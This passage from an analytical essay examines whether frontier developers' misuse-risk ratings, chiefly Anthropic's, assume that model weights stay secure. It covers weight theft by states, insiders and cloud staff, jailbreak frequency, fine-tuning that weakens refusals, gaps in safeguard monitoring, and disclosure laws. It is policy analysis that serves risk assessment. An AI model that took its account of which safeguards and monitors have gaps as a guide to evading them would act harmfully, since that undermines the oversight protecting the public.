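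| A redacted route | Not listed | Listed, with no public description |
| A customer fine-tunes the model | Not listed | Not listed, unless it is the redacted route |

The removal of the word "vast" may reflect a change of mind or only an edit. Both versions describe how many attackers would find theft very challenging, but an assessor needs the probability of a theft. The section on outsiders described an invented laboratory where opportunists, criminals and corporate spies made about 98% of the serious attempts and succeeded roughly once in a thousand tries. Theft was very challenging for the great majority of attackers, but states succeeded far more often, so the chance of at least one theft in a year was 9.7%.

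The only route with a numerical estimate is the publicly known jailbreak. In 2025, Anthropic expected one to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. It said at the time that it avoided figures for the total risk because nobody could yet make confident quantitative statements about catastrophic harm from misuse. It therefore interpreted its own standard qualitatively, as requiring it to find the most likely paths to harm and put significant obstacles in them. It acknowledged that others might interpret the standard as covering every path, including unlikely ones.

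That is a fair reason not to publish a total, but it does not explain why there is a figure for jailbreaks and not for theft. The jailbreak figure was itself a judgement, based on tests of earlier systems and made before the model's release. Anthropic's security staff could make a similar judgement about theft.

A number for theft would also better reflect Anthropic's main worry, which is sustained help. A jailbreak available one day in ten gives only about 36 scattered days of access a year. If the chance of a public leak is 5% a year, and a leak leaves half the year on average, the expected exposure is only nine days. But if a leak happens, it gives about six unbroken months of access that year, which is the kind of access a long project needs. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) warns that stolen weights would give the "persistent and unfettered access" central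 to its threat model.

The security claim has some evidence behind it. Anthropic reported in 2025 that it had added more than 100 controls, that 5.2% of its employees worked on security or closely related tasks, and that outside reviewers had suggested important improvements to the design. It also had teams simulate attacks, but did not publish how often the attacks succeeded. It called its limits on outbound data "preliminary" and said it still needed to reduce exceptions and bypasses to its controls. These details show that Anthropic took theft seriously, but an outsider could not use them to tell whether the yearly probability of theft was 1% or 10%.

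### Insiders, exempted users and fine-tuning

The security claim in the May 2025 report covers "basic insiders" and excludes "sophisticated insiders", terms that refer to access rather than skill. In the February report, Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as someone who has persistent access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. The claim therefore covers a skilled hacker in another department who would first have to break in, but not an unskilled employee who already has or can request such access.

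Requiring a second person to approve access works against both kinds of insider, so Anthropic has some protection against them despite the exclusion. It is hard to judge from outside how well this control works in practice. Two-person approval is the only one of the ten security controls in the February list from which Anthropic redacted details.

Anthropic covers exempted users better. It describes who they are, gives approximate numbers and explains how it vets them, and it expects to grant more exemptions over time. According to the inventory at the end of the report, Anthropic does not currently monitor use of its version for cleared US government staff. The argument also left out about 50,000 contractors on the human-feedback platforms, whose traffic ran without biological classifiers.

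The report mentions fine-tuning only in its list of protections for weaker models. Anthropic filters customers' training data for harmful content and runs automated tests to check whether tuning has degraded a model's refusals. It turns these checks off in a very small number of individually negotiated cases, and considers doing so only when the risk is especially low and company personnel are involved.

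The inventory suggests why Anthropic left fine-tuning out of its argument about stronger models. The most capable model that Anthropic or its customers had fine-tuned was Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic classes among the weaker ones. If customers could not fine-tune anything stronger, Anthropic was right to leave it out. But readers have to infer this from two places more than 30 pages apart, and if Anthropic let customers fine-tune a stronger model, the inference would fail without any visible change to the argument.

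Anthropic stated the condition much more plainly in 2025. In a footnote to the red-teaming requirement in its policy, which it reprinted in the security report, Anthropic warned that passing the tests "may be difficult or impossible" if the developer releases the weights or gives untrusted users unmoderated fine-tuning. This is close to the whole assumption behind a safeguard-based estimate. In the safeguards report of the same month, Anthropic also promised to reconsider its argument before offering a new form of access, giving fine-tuning as the example. The corresponding part of the February report has no such promise.

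### Whether the two claims concern the same attackers

The argument about known weapons concerns misuse by individuals and small groups with limited resources. Anthropic's security claim covers such groups if they try to steal the weights themselves. The company's 2025 list of attackers it aimed to resist includes terrorist organisations, criminal hackers, hacktivists and corporate spies.

Assumptions about theft and misuse do not match when one party steals the model and another misuses it. A terrorist group can download a copy no matter who stole it, so the chance of this depends on every possible thief, including states and employees with access. Anthropic's security claim excludes both of these. Anthropic calls the spread of a stolen model unlikely partly because theft is difficult, but it has claimed this difficulty only for the attackers its security claim covers. For other attackers,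 its argument relies on its expectation that it would notice a widely available copy and shut it down.

The mismatch is wider for novel weapons, where Anthropic fears moderately well-resourced programmes. It cites evidence that secret weapons programmes exist. Some belong to states, which its security does not cover. This did not affect the rating in February, because Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not help such a programme, whoever held the model.

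That argument gets harder to make as models improve. thezvi read the August report alongside the published evaluations of Claude Mythos 5 and thought the evaluations showed considerable uplift in biology. He noted that Anthropic had responded with very strict classifiers. If Anthropic's rating for novel weapons now depends even partly on those classifiers, it no longer covers a state that has stolen the weights.

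### What happens when a condition fails

The February report lists developments that Anthropic watches for because they might undermine its argument. The list covers changes in the threat, gaps in the safeguards, public jailbreaks, leaked credentials and the state of the bug bounty programme, which pays people who report jailbreaks. It does not include actual or suspected theft of the weights, or security weaknesses that would make theft more likely.

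Anthropic said it would notice jailbreaks, consider costly repairs and adjust its classifiers. If an exempted customer abuses the exemption, it can switch that customer's classifiers back on. In May 2025, it also said that if it learned of a change that could materially weaken its argument, a named officer would investigate and act within 30 days. A theft of the weights would presumably count as such a change, but adjusting the classifiers would not make the estimate valid again. The useful response would be to withdraw the rating, recalculate it assuming that some attackers have the model, and warn the people who defend against the harm.

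Anthropic's methods for detecting problems also have limits. It regularly sends the same test prompts to its own service and to the versions on Amazon's and Google's clouds, to check that all three block the same content. These tests could not reveal that classifiers were missing on the human-feedback platforms, because they did not cover those platforms. By February, Anthropic had de-emphasised offline monitoring, a second check on stored conversations that it had presented in 2025 as a way to find jailbreaks in use. It said the results had not been actionable enough.

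### What changed by August 2026

The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a security appendix that still excludes sophisticated insiders and governments that can string together previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic added that no frontier developer, itself included, meets the standard needed to stop those attackers. This is more candid than an unexplained exclusion, and it suggests that an assessor should not assume, without evidence, that a competitor is better protected against state attackers.

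The ten controls are also the same, but the public knows less about how well they work. In February, Anthropic redacted details from one control. In August, it redacted caveats on six of the ten and did not identify which six. This may be justified, since a list of weaknesses would help thieves. But without the caveats, the list of controls gives only an upper limit on the protection, so an assessor should give each control somewhat less credit.

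thezvi points out that Anthropic still protects its weights at AI Safety Level 3, which it introduced in May 2025, although it now has the more capable Model 2. A more capable model raises U, the yearly harm without safeguards. If U doubles and the chance of theft stays the same, the harm from stolen copies also doubles.

Holding back the most dangerous version of a model does not reduce this risk if a public version has the same weights. According to the commentary, Claude Fable 5, which is generally available, and Claude Mythos 5, which only invited customers can use, have identical weights. Fable 5 has broader classifiers, but a thief would leave those behind. Anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore have the restricted model too. When a developer reports that it has limited access to a model, an assessor should ask whether the weights differ from those of the public version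 or only the safeguards do.

These questions can't be applied to cyberattacks, because there is no estimate to examine. Offensive hacking is not one of the four threat models in Anthropic's policy, so the August report has no chapter or rating for it, even though hacking incidents led to much of what changed in the report. thezvi finds the omission odd. Readers who want an estimate of misuse risk for hacking, with or without weight theft, have to build it from other documents.

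Nobody outside Anthropic has to confirm the redacted parts of its risk report. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has a section on external review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees Anthropic, can request an external review of the report, but according to thezvi, it had not done so for August.

### Other developers

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the published safety policies of frontier developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. METR found that every policy commits the developer to protecting the weights of more dangerous models from increasingly sophisticated thieves, and to safeguards against misuse of deployed models.

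A developer can promise to secure the weights in one chapter of its policy and to resist jailbreaks in another without saying whether its misuse rating assumes that the security holds. The policies are also plans for what the developer will do when a model becomes more capable, so the documents that accompany a particular model are the better place to look for the probability of theft at the time of release.

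The next table applies the questions to OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, and lists what an assessor should ask for next.

| Developer | What it has published or committed to | What to ask for next |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | For gpt-oss (August 2025), a misuse estimate that assumed attackers had the weights and could fine-tune freely | The same test for its closed models |
| Google | A framework (2026) that counts misuse of stolen models as misuse risk | The probability of theft, and the effect of fine-tuning on Gemini models open to customers |
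| Meta | A commitment to protect the weights of dangerous models, alongside some models with published weights | For published models, tests with the safeguards removed |
| xAI | A commitment to protect the weights of dangerous models | Whether its misuse rating assumes that nobody steals them |

Of these estimates, only OpenAI's for gpt-oss doesn't need a probability of theft. If OpenAI ran the same test on a closed model, it would also have to estimate how likely theft is.

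Google counts stolen models as misuse, so its estimates of misuse risk should include them. The question of customers' fine-tuning access is more pressing at Google, which offers a fine-tuning service, than at a developer that lets customers tune only old models.

### The dispute over which thieves matter

Some people hold that a developer worried about terrorists or lone attackers needs to stop only opportunistic theft. Anthropic adopts this view in its industry-wide recommendations. It asks for precautions against opportunistic theft, such as central control over the outside software and updates that staff install, for models that could help people with basic technical training make known weapons. It asks for security roughly in line with RAND's Level 4 for models that could help expert teams make novel weapons. According to thezvi's summary of the current policy, the standard is higher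 still for models that could automate AI research, whose theft should not significantly raise the risk even if malicious insiders have high levels of access.

The case for the lowest tier depends on who would gain from a stolen model. A state that wanted a known biological weapon could probably make one without a chatbot, so a stolen model wouldn't help it much. It would also have reasons to keep the model secret, because a public leak would reveal the theft and help its rivals. A small group that lacks the skill to make a weapon probably also lacks the skill to break into a well-defended company.

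thezvi rejects the first step. A well-resourced group may be able to do something already and still do it sooner, or more often, if it becomes much easier. His verdict on leaving states out of scope is "No good". For the small groups, the important objection is that a state may lose control of its copy, pass it to an ally or employ someone who sells it.

The importance of this objection depends on how often states let stolen copies out. The earlier example of the invented laboratory assumed that 2% of the copies states steal reach the public, which made states responsible for just over a quarter of public leaks. States would cause half of those leaks if the share were about 5%, and two thirds if it were 10%. Someone who thinks states almost never lose control of stolen files can reasonably leave them out of an estimate about novices, but not someone who thinks the share is 5%.

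Leaving insiders out of scope also makes little difference if two-person approval works, but is otherwise a serious omission. If 2,000 employees could each copy the weights alone, made an assumed total of 0.02 copies a year, and 30% of those copies became public, insiders would cause about 0.006 public leaks a year, as many as all outsiders together. With two-person approval as effective as in the earlier example, insiders would add only about 5% to the leaks caused by outsiders.

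A version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) listed corporate espionage teams among the attackers the company would resist. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on an online forum, argues that this commitment must cover espionage teams at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which compete with Anthropic and also run Claude on their own clouds. The post concludes that Anthropic probably doesn't meet the commitment.

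Anthropic answered that the policy excludes sophisticated insiders. On that reading, a cloud company employee who can reach the systems that process the weights counts as an insider, despite not working for Anthropic. Critics replied that few readers would guess this from the text, and that the exclusion could cover hundreds of people with both motive and opportunity. However, Anthropic does require its cloud partners to have equivalent controls, including two-person review and protection against insiders.

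Cloud staff need their own row in the estimate, whatever label an assessor gives them. That row should cover both the risk that an individual acts alone and the risk that the company decides to take the model. If each of 300 employees had a one in 100,000 chance of acting alone in a given year, together they would add only about 0.003 a year to the estimated rate. The chance that the company takes the model does not grow with the number of employees, and it is probably small because a cloud provider would risk losing contracts and face lawsuits. A company that took the model would also have good reason to keep it private, so this kind of theft matters more for competition between developers than for terrorism.

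### What the law makes developers disclose

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to give those models adequate cybersecurity protection. The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Developers that sign its chapter on safety and security commit to enough protection to keep the risks from theft and unauthorised access acceptable. They must also set a security goal that names the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders, as well as outsiders who don't work for a state.

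The Code therefore covers two of the questions well: whether the developer considers theft, and which thieves the developer claims to stop. It does not require a yearly probability of theft. Developers send their full reports to the EU's AI Office, and the public may see only summaries. The security commitment also exempts any model less capable than an available open-weight model. This follows the same logic as subtracting the harm attackers could cause with open-weight models. Meta declined to sign the Code when it was published, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

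California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by outsiders or insiders, though a developer can comply by describing limited defences against insiders. When it releases a new model, the developer must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment. It may redact details for reasons such as security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those reasons allow.

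California also requires developers to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. Under the law's provision on weights, a theft counts only if it results in death or injury. A developer that discovered a theft that had caused neither might therefore have no duty under that provision to tell the state, even though the theft had removed the basis for its published misuse rating. Other provisions, contracts or securities rules could still require disclosure.

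New York amended its RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, to resemble California's law more closely. The act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

Developers may keep their legal documents separate from their risk reports. Anthropic writes that its February report may meet some regulatory requirements but is not meant to cover them all, and that the company addresses SB 53's definitions elsewhere. An assessor should therefore read the compliance framework alongside the risk report and check that both make the same assumptions about who might steal the weights.

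METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a developer might combine the duties, drawing mainly on the EU Code and secondarily on SB 53 and existing company policies. METR warns that the draft may not fully comply with either the Code or SB 53. The framework's outline covers what a model report should contain and when the developer should update it. A developer could use those entries to state that its misuse rating assumes the weights are secure, give the probability that they are not, and commit to replacing the rating after a theft.
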